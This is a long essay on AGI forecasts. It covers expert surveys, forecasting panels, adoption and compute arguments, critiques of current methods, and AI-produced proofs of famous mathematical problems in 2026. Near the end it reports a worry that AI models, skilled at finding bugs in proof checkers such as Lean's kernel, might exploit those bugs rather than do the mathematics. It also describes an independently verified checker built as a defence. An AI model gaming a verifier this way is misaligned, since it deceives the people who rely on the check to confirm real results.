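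The November revision complicates the charge of self-confirmation. The group's members moved well away from their August views in response to the evidence, and if METR's estimate is right, their parameters had been too cautious. But they kept the existing model and selected the simulations that fitted the new measurement. They tried to find out why the model had failed to predict that measurement, but could not reach a firm conclusion.

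## The view that AGI is more likely decades away

The early dates come mainly from small teams of modellers who draw heavily on one company's data. Larger groups of forecasters expect AGI later. AI researchers in the longest-running survey give a 50% chance of AGI by the early 2040s, and a standing panel of experts gives the same chance by about 2050. These forecasters mostly don't expect AI to stall soon. The panel's experts expect it to be at least as important as electricity by 2040, but they think a machine able to outdo skilled professionals at almost everything is probably decades away.

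### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. For the latest round, in December 2024, it wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of five conferences or in one journal. According to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), about 10% (2,052 people) answered, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

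The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reaches 50% for the survey's two milestones.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI (every task) | Full automation of labour (every occupation) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In a 2016 survey, 352 respondents gave 2061 as the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The date hardly changed for six years, then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months to October 2023 and another five years earlier in the next fourteen months. Forecasters who had fully accounted for the evidence would move their dates later about as often as earlier. A run of revisions in one direction suggests that researchers have been slow to update their forecasts, and that a new survey would give an earlier date again. However,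 there have been only three revisions, and different people answered each time.

Respondents also gave the 2042 figure 21 months before it was published, and before almost everything that moved the AI Futures Project's dates forward in 2026. According to Portfolio, the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies too, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws it.

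People inside those companies may well expect faster progress. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with American adults and found that 91% of staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of adults. The polls covered 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults in August 2026, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. Staff work with the newest models every day, and they have more reason to believe in them. Academic researchers may fall anywhere between the two groups, so nobody can use these figures to correct the survey.

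Mowshowitz's *AI Impacts Survey* calls HLMI a very high bar, partly because it includes physical work. Researchers who expect robots to lag behind would presumably have given an earlier date for intellectual work alone.

### Asking about tasks or about occupations

In every survey round, respondents put full automation of labour decades after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). If anything, full automation of labour should come first, since HLMI also covers tasks that belong to no occupation. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts still doesn't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may contribute.

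AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, so individual respondents weren't contradicting themselves (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to economic deployment, which they think full automation requires in addition to capability. But AI Impacts asked about feasibility in both cases and told respondents to ignore adoption. Some may have thought about adoption anyway, since a question about surgeons brings to mind licences, lawsuits and nervous patients in a way that a question about "tasks" does not.

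The two framings differ much less on the chance of an early arrival. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that the combined forecast gave a 10% chance of arrival by 2027 for tasks and by 2037 for occupations, a gap of ten years, compared with 69 years at the median.

Some of the later dates also depend on how the analyst processes the answers. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) describes two steps that require judgement, which are fitting a probability distribution to each person's answers and combining the distributions. Suppose a respondent gives a 5% chance within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 25% within 50. She hasn't said when the chance reaches 50%, so that year depends on which curve the analyst fits. One reasonable curve might put it in 2110 and another in 2150. A median beyond the years people considered, as 2098 may be, is therefore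 less reliable than one within them.

So there is no single date that AI researchers expect. HLMI is closer to what most people mean by AGI, but quoting only 2042 means choosing the wording that produced the earlier answer.

### Expert panels and forecasting sites

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel its AGI question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Both dates are conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists.

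LEAP's experts gave a later date than AI Impacts' researchers, although they answered sixteen months later and their milestone was easier, since it leaves out physical work. This is probably because LEAP includes economists and policy researchers, who may expect more obstacles outside the laboratory, and because its experts were asked when colleagues will agree that AGI exists. Confusingly, a footnote in the institute's own summary describes the milestone as beating "the top human performance", which is harder than beating the 90th-percentile professional, the standard in the question itself.

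Other answers from the same survey show where the panel parts from people who expect AGI soon. When it began, METR's 80% time horizon stood at 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours by 2030. These figures imply two very different rates:

- from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months: 1.2 doublings, or one every seven months
- from 3.4 to 8 hours in three to four years: 1.2 doublings, or one about every three years

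The experts therefore seem to expect a steady trend to slow sharply soon after 2026, although the medians for two questions may not match any one person's view. The superforecasters expected 8 hours in 2028, which implies a milder slowdown. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos, close to what both groups had expected for December.

The panel has raised its expectations of AI only slightly. The institute asked how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, where electricity is at level 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. In the spring survey, experts gave a 24% chance to level 9 and 11% to level 10, or about a one-in-three chance that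 AI will be at least as important as agriculture by 2040.

Experts disagree widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

Metaculus users expect AGI sooner than either group. Between 2025 and July 2026, their median date for weakly general AI moved nine months later, to August 2028, while their median date for general AI moved eight months earlier, to October 2032. The date for the easier milestone may have moved later, despite fast progress that year, because a single system has to pass four particular tests and somebody has to run them. Both shifts are small compared with those of the preceding years, when, according to Sarma and colleagues, expert forecasts moved substantially from mid-century towards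 the near term.

A lower bar for AGI gives much earlier estimates. In October 2026 Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had written or contributed to papers on AI. It defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% thought such a system already existed and another 44% expected one within five years. Just over half of the respondents thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so some of them must expect that breakthrough soon or believe it has already happened. The poll is too small to set against the larger surveys, but its respondents, unlike AI Impacts', had seen the models of 2026.

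### Why adoption may take decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known case for gradual change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish three processes that people often treat as one. Researchers invent better methods, companies turn them into useful products, and organisations change how they work to use those products. The last is usually the slowest. A chatbot can reach millions of people within weeks, but a hospital that wants to rely on one for diagnosis has to test it on its own patients, settle who is liable for its mistakes, and retrain its staff. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did.

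Their argument is mainly about AI's effects, and they don't consider AGI a useful milestone. But the argument also bears on when AGI might arrive, because they think slow adoption slows the improvement of AI itself. They argue that developers can learn much of what a job requires only by putting a system to work in it. Self-driving cars are one of their examples. Developers had to improve them through years of cautious driving on real roads, because a mistake could kill someone, and laboratory work could not have replaced that experience.

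Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, estimates the "diffusion gap", the time between an AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and one that actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that it is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. Personal computers took about twenty years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs, but AI has so far spread faster in nearly every way. Adding ten years to his median of 2034 for AGI suggests that AI will do half of knowledge-work jobs by roughly the mid-2040s, though medians don't add exactly. Someone who expects AGI in the 2030s can therefore agree with much of what Narayanan and Kapoor predict for the economy.

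Economists doubt that even very capable AI would raise growth quickly. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes a study by Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve and his colleagues. They presented three scenarios for AI progress up to 2030 to 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. In the moderate scenario, forecasters expected AI to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. In the rapid one, which comes close to AGI, only the AI specialists expected growth above 4% a year. So according to these forecasters, something close to AGI could exist in 2030 without extraordinary economic growth.

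The main difficulty for the slow-adoption argument is that AI companies can use their own AI to automate research without persuading regulators or retraining hospital staff. Their employees already seem to gain more from AI than other workers do. In the survey by Sacher and colleagues, 59% of Anthropic's staff said that AI cut the time they need for a task by at least three-quarters, against 26% of Americans who use AI at work. Anthropic's staff also expected AI to be able to do 75% of their work by 2030, while American workers expected 28% of theirs, as NDTV reports. Slow adoption in banks and hospitals would delay AGI only if automated AI research isn't enough to produce it and the missing abilities have to come from ordinary workplaces.

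### Limits on computing power and data

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI and computing power, argues that developers have relied on increases in compute that can't continue at the same rate. Suppose, for example, that a company uses 100 units of compute for pretraining and 1 for reinforcement learning. Raising the second figure to 10 increases the total by only 9%. Once reinforcement learning also takes 100 units, another tenfold increase makes the total five and a half times as large. In December 2025, Kokotajlo gave much the same reason for expecting a slowdown, but the evidence of 2026 changed his mind.

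Others also expect limits on growth. The 2026 report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, an international panel of experts, concludes that developers are running into limits on both data and computing power, according to Smith (2026) in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*. Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, expects a worldwide compute shortage around 2028. Even Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in training compute and staff to slow, leaving aside any help from automated research, but they dispute how long the slowdown would delay AGI.

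The delay depends on how much more effective compute AGI needs. Suppose it needs a thousand times as much as today's best models. At the thirteenfold annual growth that Kwa's figures imply for January 2026, developers would reach that level in under three years. At threefold growth they would take a little over six years, and at 1.5-fold growth about seventeen. Slower growth in compute therefore delays AGI until mid-century only if growth nearly stops or AGI needs far more than a thousandfold increase.

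Another argument for later dates is that many kinds of work offer AI little to learn from. Mathematics and programming are unusually favourable because people have published huge amounts of both, and a computer can check whether a program works or a formal proof is valid, so a model can practise millions of times. A manager, by contrast, may wait years to find out whether she chose the right market, and she probably never wrote down how she decided. Alexander adds that less training data exists for the best people's work, so progress might slow as AI approaches their level. Either problem could delay AGI as LEAP defines it for a long time. The AI has to outperform nine in ten professionals in every non-physical occupation, so one profession with little data is enough to delay it.

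Evidence from ordinary office work only partly supports this argument. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and collected over 60,000 ratings of AI's work from people experienced in those tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. AI improved steadily across many kinds of task, whereas a lack of data in most occupations would be expected to produce rapid progress in a few areas and little elsewhere.

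But the study covered only tasks that a language model could attempt in text, so it leaves out much of the work for which data may be scarcest. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030, at a quality that is "minimally sufficient". LEAP's milestone sets a much higher standard, work that beats nine professionals in ten, so AI could meet their forecast in 2030 and still be many years short of that milestone.

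### How earlier forecasts turned out

Some of these groups' short-range forecasts can now be checked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks to humanity with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Its report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Language models did much better than expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and the reading of long texts.

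Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a LEAP panellist, checked more recent forecasts, including his own. He published the results in October 2026 as *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The table combines his figures with some of the institute's.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Reached in July 2025 |
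| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most panellists) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above the panel's average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most panellists) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
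| Large effects on GDP and employment | None by now (most forecasters) | None |

The Olympiad figures come from a post by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). Forecasters were even further off on research mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median forecast for when AI would solve an important open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. An AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians haven't yet validated the result.

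Forecasters also underestimated how soon AI would become good at forecasting. In *How well can large language models predict the future*, the Forecasting Research Institute recalled that Nate Silver had expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen had said one to two. By July 2026, the institute had reported that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, its own test of predictions about real events.

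Todd gives two reasons for his forecasting errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how test scores rise. If a model's score on a hard test doubles from 2% to 4%, an equal improvement would take a score of 10% to 20%, not 12%. Someone who adds percentage points will expect slow progress until shortly before the test becomes easy for AI. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes.

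The heads of AI companies made the opposite but smaller error of expecting advances too soon. Todd found that what they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen months.

Todd's scoring is somewhat unfair to the cautious forecasters because he did it before the year was over. A forecast for the end of 2026 that was too low can be proved wrong in July, if the real figure has already passed it, but one that was too high can't be proved wrong until December. Todd's prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may prove too high. He also relied heavily on benchmarks, which people tend to design for abilities that AI is about to acquire. Neither point is enough to explain errors as large as those on FrontierMath, where AI passed his end-of-2026 forecast a full year early.

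### What a missed forecast implies about the date of AGI

Forecasters who underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks should probably bring their AGI dates forward, if the same assumption lies behind both forecasts. LEAP's experts seem to make such an assumption when they forecast that the time horizon will soon grow much more slowly. How far the date should move depends on how much of the remaining progress is in abilities like those the benchmarks test. Suppose a forecaster in 2026 expects AGI in 2050, 24 years away, and then learns that AI is improving twice as fast as she thought. If everything AGI requires is improving at double speed, her new date is 2038. If only half of the remaining progress is in abilities like those the benchmarks test, and the rest is no faster than she expected, her date moves to 2044. If the slowest part is learning to do work for which almost no data exists,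 and that will take 24 years however good AI becomes at mathematics, her date stays at 2050.

Good benchmark results are therefore weak evidence against anyone who expected AI to pass the tests quickly but struggle with real jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that tests are a poor guide to usefulness at work. The results are stronger evidence against the panellists, who predicted slow progress on the tests themselves.

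The accurate forecasts about GDP and employment are weaker evidence for late AGI than they seem. Todd thought there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he also expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while. Since both sides predicted the same thing, we can't tell from the outcome which is right about AGI. Revenue is more informative. Customers are paying $100 billion a year for AI, so the forecasters who expected less underestimated demand for it as well as its abilities. But a company may pay for AI long before it reorganises around it, and workers were using AI for under 6% of their tasks at the end of 2025.

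A better test needs a forecast that the two sides disagree on and that can soon be checked. METR's 80% time horizon may provide one. If it keeps doubling every four to seven months from the level METR published in May 2026, it will reach 8 hours by about March 2027. The median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 50% chance that it would reach 8 hours by 2030.

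## The view that AGI is out of reach of current methods

Some researchers think today's methods will never produce AGI, whereas someone who expects AGI in 2050 may still think these methods will get there slowly. The researchers' view has three versions. The mildest is that no existing system is AGI. A stronger one is that larger models and longer training won't produce AGI without a new invention. The strongest is that machine learning can't produce AGI at all. People often use evidence for one version to argue for another. For example, a model that fails a puzzle a child can solve isn't AGI, but next year's model may solve it.

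### Whether any current system is AGI

Most of the researchers in the Cybernews poll didn't think AGI existed yet. The best-known attempt to measure what is missing is ARC-AGI, a series of tests from the ARC Prize foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its tests therefore measure how quickly a system learns something unfamiliar and reward stored knowledge as little as possible.

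The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that a player has to explore to find out what the controls do, work out the rules, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. People can solve all of the games, which ARC Prize tried on about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles.

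Earlier in 2026, AI could barely play the games in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's model and 0.18% for Anthropic's. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories to fit the model's context window.

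| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected the score more than the model's reasoning effort did. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the Standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7%. OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed GPT-5.6 Sol finishing all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

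The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models, because they all play under the same conditions, but the Provider Adapter is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, who remember what they were thinking a move ago. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra AGI. It thinks an AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, and Astra solved less than two-thirds of them that way. When it launched the test, it also said that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of human work. This doesn't change the standard for AGI, because passing a test can be necessary without being sufficient. But the games no longer give much reason to think that people learn unfamiliar tasks more efficiently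 than AI does.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Gary Marcus, who criticised Legg's definition, is one of its many co-authors. The paper's scoring system is meant to cover the whole range of human cognition, and gives equal weight to ten broad abilities taken from a standard psychological theory of intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full or nearly full marks for general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

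The total score can mislead because the ten abilities can't fully substitute for each other. A system with full marks on nine of them and no long-term memory would score 90% but couldn't remember a customer from one day to the next. The scores for individual abilities are more useful because they show that one ability didn't improve at all during two years of rapid progress, which suggests that more of the same training might not supply it.

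### Why larger models may not be enough

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for its 2025 panel on the future of AI research. About 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

The survey question wasn't about when AGI would arrive, though journalists often cite this figure as evidence that it is far off. A respondent who expects the missing idea in 2027 and one who expects it in 2127 would both have answered "unlikely". "Current approaches" also meant those of early 2025. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning and on systems of many cooperating agents, and it isn't clear whether respondents would count these as scaling or as something new.

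Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, argues that language models learn from the wrong material. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If her eyes send her brain two megabytes a second, she has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as the text used to train a large model, which would take a person many thousands of years to read. Yet the child understands better than the model how objects fall and what happens when she pushes them. LeCun wants "world models" that learn from video and other sensory data to predict the consequences of actions, and use those predictions to plan.

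The comparison is suggestive, but most of what the eyes send to the brain is redundant, since one moment looks much like the next. Children born blind take in far less data and still grow up to be intelligent. Definitions of AGI that leave out manual work also may not require a child's understanding of how objects fall.

LeCun also argues that a model that produces its answer one piece at a time will eventually go wrong. If each step has a probability e of a mistake that can't be undone, the chance of getting through n steps is (1 − e)ⁿ. With one mistake in a thousand steps:

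- after 1,000 steps: 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%
- after 10,000 steps: 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.005%

The formula is correct, but it assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. A programmer makes far more than one error per thousand lines and still produces working software, because she tests it and fixes what fails. Whether the formula applies to AI therefore depends on whether AI can find its own mistakes, which varies with the kind of work.

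Marcus has argued for over twenty years that neural networks perform well on cases close to their training examples but unpredictably on cases further away. In 2025 a team at Apple gave critics like him an example. Models that could solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, failed completely once the puzzle had enough discs, even though the method stays the same. Defenders of the models replied that the full list of moves was too long for them to write out, but that they could write a short program that solved the puzzle.

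Marcus wants developers to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, meaning explicit rules and programs like those in older AI. When companies gave their models tools for running code, he said this vindicated him. Counting such models as hybrids makes his claim easier to defend but less important for forecasting, because the leading companies already build them. Even if he is right about pure language models, those companies could still reach AGI on schedule.

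Chollet distinguishes skill from intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently a system acquires skills it was not prepared for. With enough examples, a developer can give a system almost any skill, as chess programs show. More training data makes a model look more intelligent because fewer tasks are new to it. Chollet's argument was strongest against models that answered immediately from what they had learned. He accepted that models which work through a new problem before answering were a real change, and in 2025 he said he had shortened his estimate for AGI from about ten years to about five.

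Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran Tesla's work on self-driving, is the least radical of the four. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he put AGI about a decade away and called the remaining problems difficult but solvable. He expects progress to resemble that of self-driving cars, where a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first "nine", and each further nine (99%, then 99.9%, and so on) takes about as much work as the one before. He also thinks reinforcement learning is inefficient, because a model that reaches the right answer is rewarded for every step it took, including the wrong turns.

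### The missing abilities

People who think current methods are incomplete tend to name the same gaps. According to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide), Hassabis listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning in an April 2026 interview. Karpathy had named continual learning six months earlier, and Hendrycks and colleagues had measured the gap in memory.

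Continual learning means getting better at a job by doing it. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so whatever it learns during a task exists only in its context, the text it is working from at the time. Developers can't simply keep training it on each day's work, because neural networks tend to lose old abilities as they learn new ones and a single correction from a manager is very little to learn from.

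A related problem is remembering what happened. Suppose an office worker reads, hears and writes 50,000 words a day, and a model's context holds 750,000 words. The context would be full after 15 working days, or three weeks, when a new employee is usually still learning the job. After that, the model has to rely on notes or summaries, which leave out whatever seemed unimportant at the time.

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that better engineering can solve part of the memory problem. Its score rose from 62.7% to over 98% when the harness preserved its reasoning, with no change to its training. But the games are short, and the model kept nothing from one game that would make it a better player in general. Preserving reasoning this way would not be enough for an AI that has to spend a year learning how a particular hospital works.

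Consistency is harder to measure. Tom's Guide notes that models which solve difficult mathematics problems still make basic logical mistakes and give wrong answers confidently. This inconsistency matters more to a user than the average quality of the answers. An assistant that gets one answer in a hundred wrong can work alone if its mistakes are easy to spot, but somebody has to check every answer if the mistakes look like correct answers.

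If current methods lack an ability that AGI needs, that delays AGI only until someone finds a way to add it. Hassabis names these gaps and still expects AGI within a few years, and Kokotajlo expects automated researchers to close them. Researchers have studied how to stop networks forgetting since the late 1980s and still have no generally accepted method, which is the best reason to think a solution is far off. However, companies had little commercial reason to solve the problem until their models were good enough to use for work.

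### A proof that machine learning cannot succeed

The most radical claim is that nobody can create AGI by learning from data. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that human thought may be a form of computation, so that AGI is possible in principle. But they argue mathematically that the computation required to learn it from data is intractable, which means that the work grows explosively with the size of the problem. If the work doubles with every additional bit of input, for example, 100 bits take about 10³⁰ steps, compared with a million if it grows with the cube of the input.

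They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has every advantage. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, which pairs situations with the ways people might behave in them, and the examples contain no errors. She has to find a program below a fixed size that behaves appropriately slightly more often than random guessing would. The proof that she can't do this efficiently has four steps:

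1. Take a different task, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Somebody supplies a distribution and promises that either some short program fits it perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The task is to say which.
2. Earlier work in complexity theory showed that this task is at least as hard as every problem in NP, a large class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient method can solve all of them.
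3. Suppose Dr Ingenia has an efficient learning method. Run it on the supplied distribution and test the resulting program on fresh examples. If it beats chance, a short program fits. If it doesn't, none does.
4. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, and with it every problem in NP. Since almost nobody believes this is possible, her method can't exist.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, points out that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the distribution. Step 3 requires a method that works on any distribution, including ones constructed to be as hard as possible, but Dr Ingenia only needs one that works on human behaviour. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure, since people in similar situations tend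 to do similar things and reuse the same words and concepts.

Finding the shortest tour of a set of cities is also at least as hard as every problem in NP, yet computers have found the shortest tours through many thousands of real towns. The general problem is hard because of its worst cases, and real maps aren't among them. The proof also uses no particular fact about human behaviour, so the same four steps would show that no machine can learn to translate French efficiently.

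Guerzhoy thinks that repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" behaviour precisely enough to show that learning it is hard. It would also require accounting for the fact that any real learning system favours some patterns over others, and that this bias may suit the data. Nobody has done either. The proof shows that no efficient method can learn every possible behaviour from examples, but it doesn't show that machine learning can't produce AGI. Nobody has proved that human behaviour is easy to learn, either.

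### What AI proved in autumn 2026

The best recent evidence against the critics comes from mathematics. A long proof needs thousands of correct steps in a row, and a model can't copy the solution to an open problem from its training text. Between September and November 2026, AI companies announced solutions to several of the most famous open problems. Some of these solutions have been checked much more thoroughly than others.

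Most of the checking used Lean, a programming language for proofs. A small program called the kernel verifies each step. If the kernel accepts the code, the stated theorem follows from the axioms. People still have to check that this theorem matches the famous problem, and that the code contains no gaps or extra assumptions.

| Result | Announced by | Formal check |
|---|---|---|
| The Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down | OpenAI, 8 September | Lean proof written by GPT-6 Astra, verified and published by OpenAI |
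| The Euler equations can break down with no outside force | OpenAI, 8 September | Lean proof published by OpenAI |
| Many smaller open problems | OpenAI, October | Lean proofs from OpenAI for many, none for the rest |
| The Kakeya conjecture holds in every dimension; the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | OpenAI, 26 October | None reported; proofs public |
| Yang–Mills theory exists | OpenAI, 26 October | None reported; proof withheld |
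| The Riemann Hypothesis is true | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, 20 November | Certified by the Lean and Mathlib communities, using several independent checkers |
| VP is not equal to VNP, a relative of the P versus NP problem | Anthropic, November | None reported |

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the prize problem is whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives an example of a flow that does this, starting from rest under a smooth outside force, which counts as a solution under the official rules. One group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Astra took another 17 hours to produce and check the Lean version. People chose the problem, gave different groups different versions of it, and passed the most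 useful ideas between groups.

Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, but the check doesn't validate the 166-page paper that came with it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared that paper with the Lean code and found that they contain different arguments. In one place, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the Lean code needs five and so proves a weaker statement. In another, they reach different bounds by different methods.

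They use a school-level example to show how easily this can happen. They gave Astra a true statement about a cubic polynomial, along with a "proof" that factorised it wrongly, and asked for a Lean version. Astra returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, even though the original proof was wrong. Bastounis and colleagues argue that readers can't rely on Lean to rule out an error in OpenAI's paper, but they don't claim that it contains one. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

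Mathematicians were also close to solving the Navier–Stokes problem themselves. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had just solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Buckmaster said they had Lean-verified proofs too. The mathematician Martin Hairer said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that everyone had agreed Navier–Stokes would be the next Millennium problem to be solved.

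OpenAI's October results are harder to assess. Mowshowitz said the first batch solved 90 of the top 500 open problems, using an average of three hours of computing each. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs might contain errors. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills, a theory that underlies particle physics, and is keeping it private until a committee of five physicists is convinced it is correct. The claim covers only the theory's existence, but the prize problem also requires a proof about the masses of its particles.

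The Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, has had much the most thorough check. Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

- The statement is the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, which experts in number theory had already vetted.
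- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several separately written checkers accepted the exported proof.

The fourth check mattered more in 2026 than it would have before because AI models had become good at finding bugs in proof checkers, including Lean's kernel, as the Lean developer Joachim Breitner explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026). Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug rather than do the mathematics, though Breitner hasn't seen one do so unprompted. He had therefore written a checker, with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, and it accepted Alpöge's proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. His checks also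 cover a version of the theorem for a wider family of functions.

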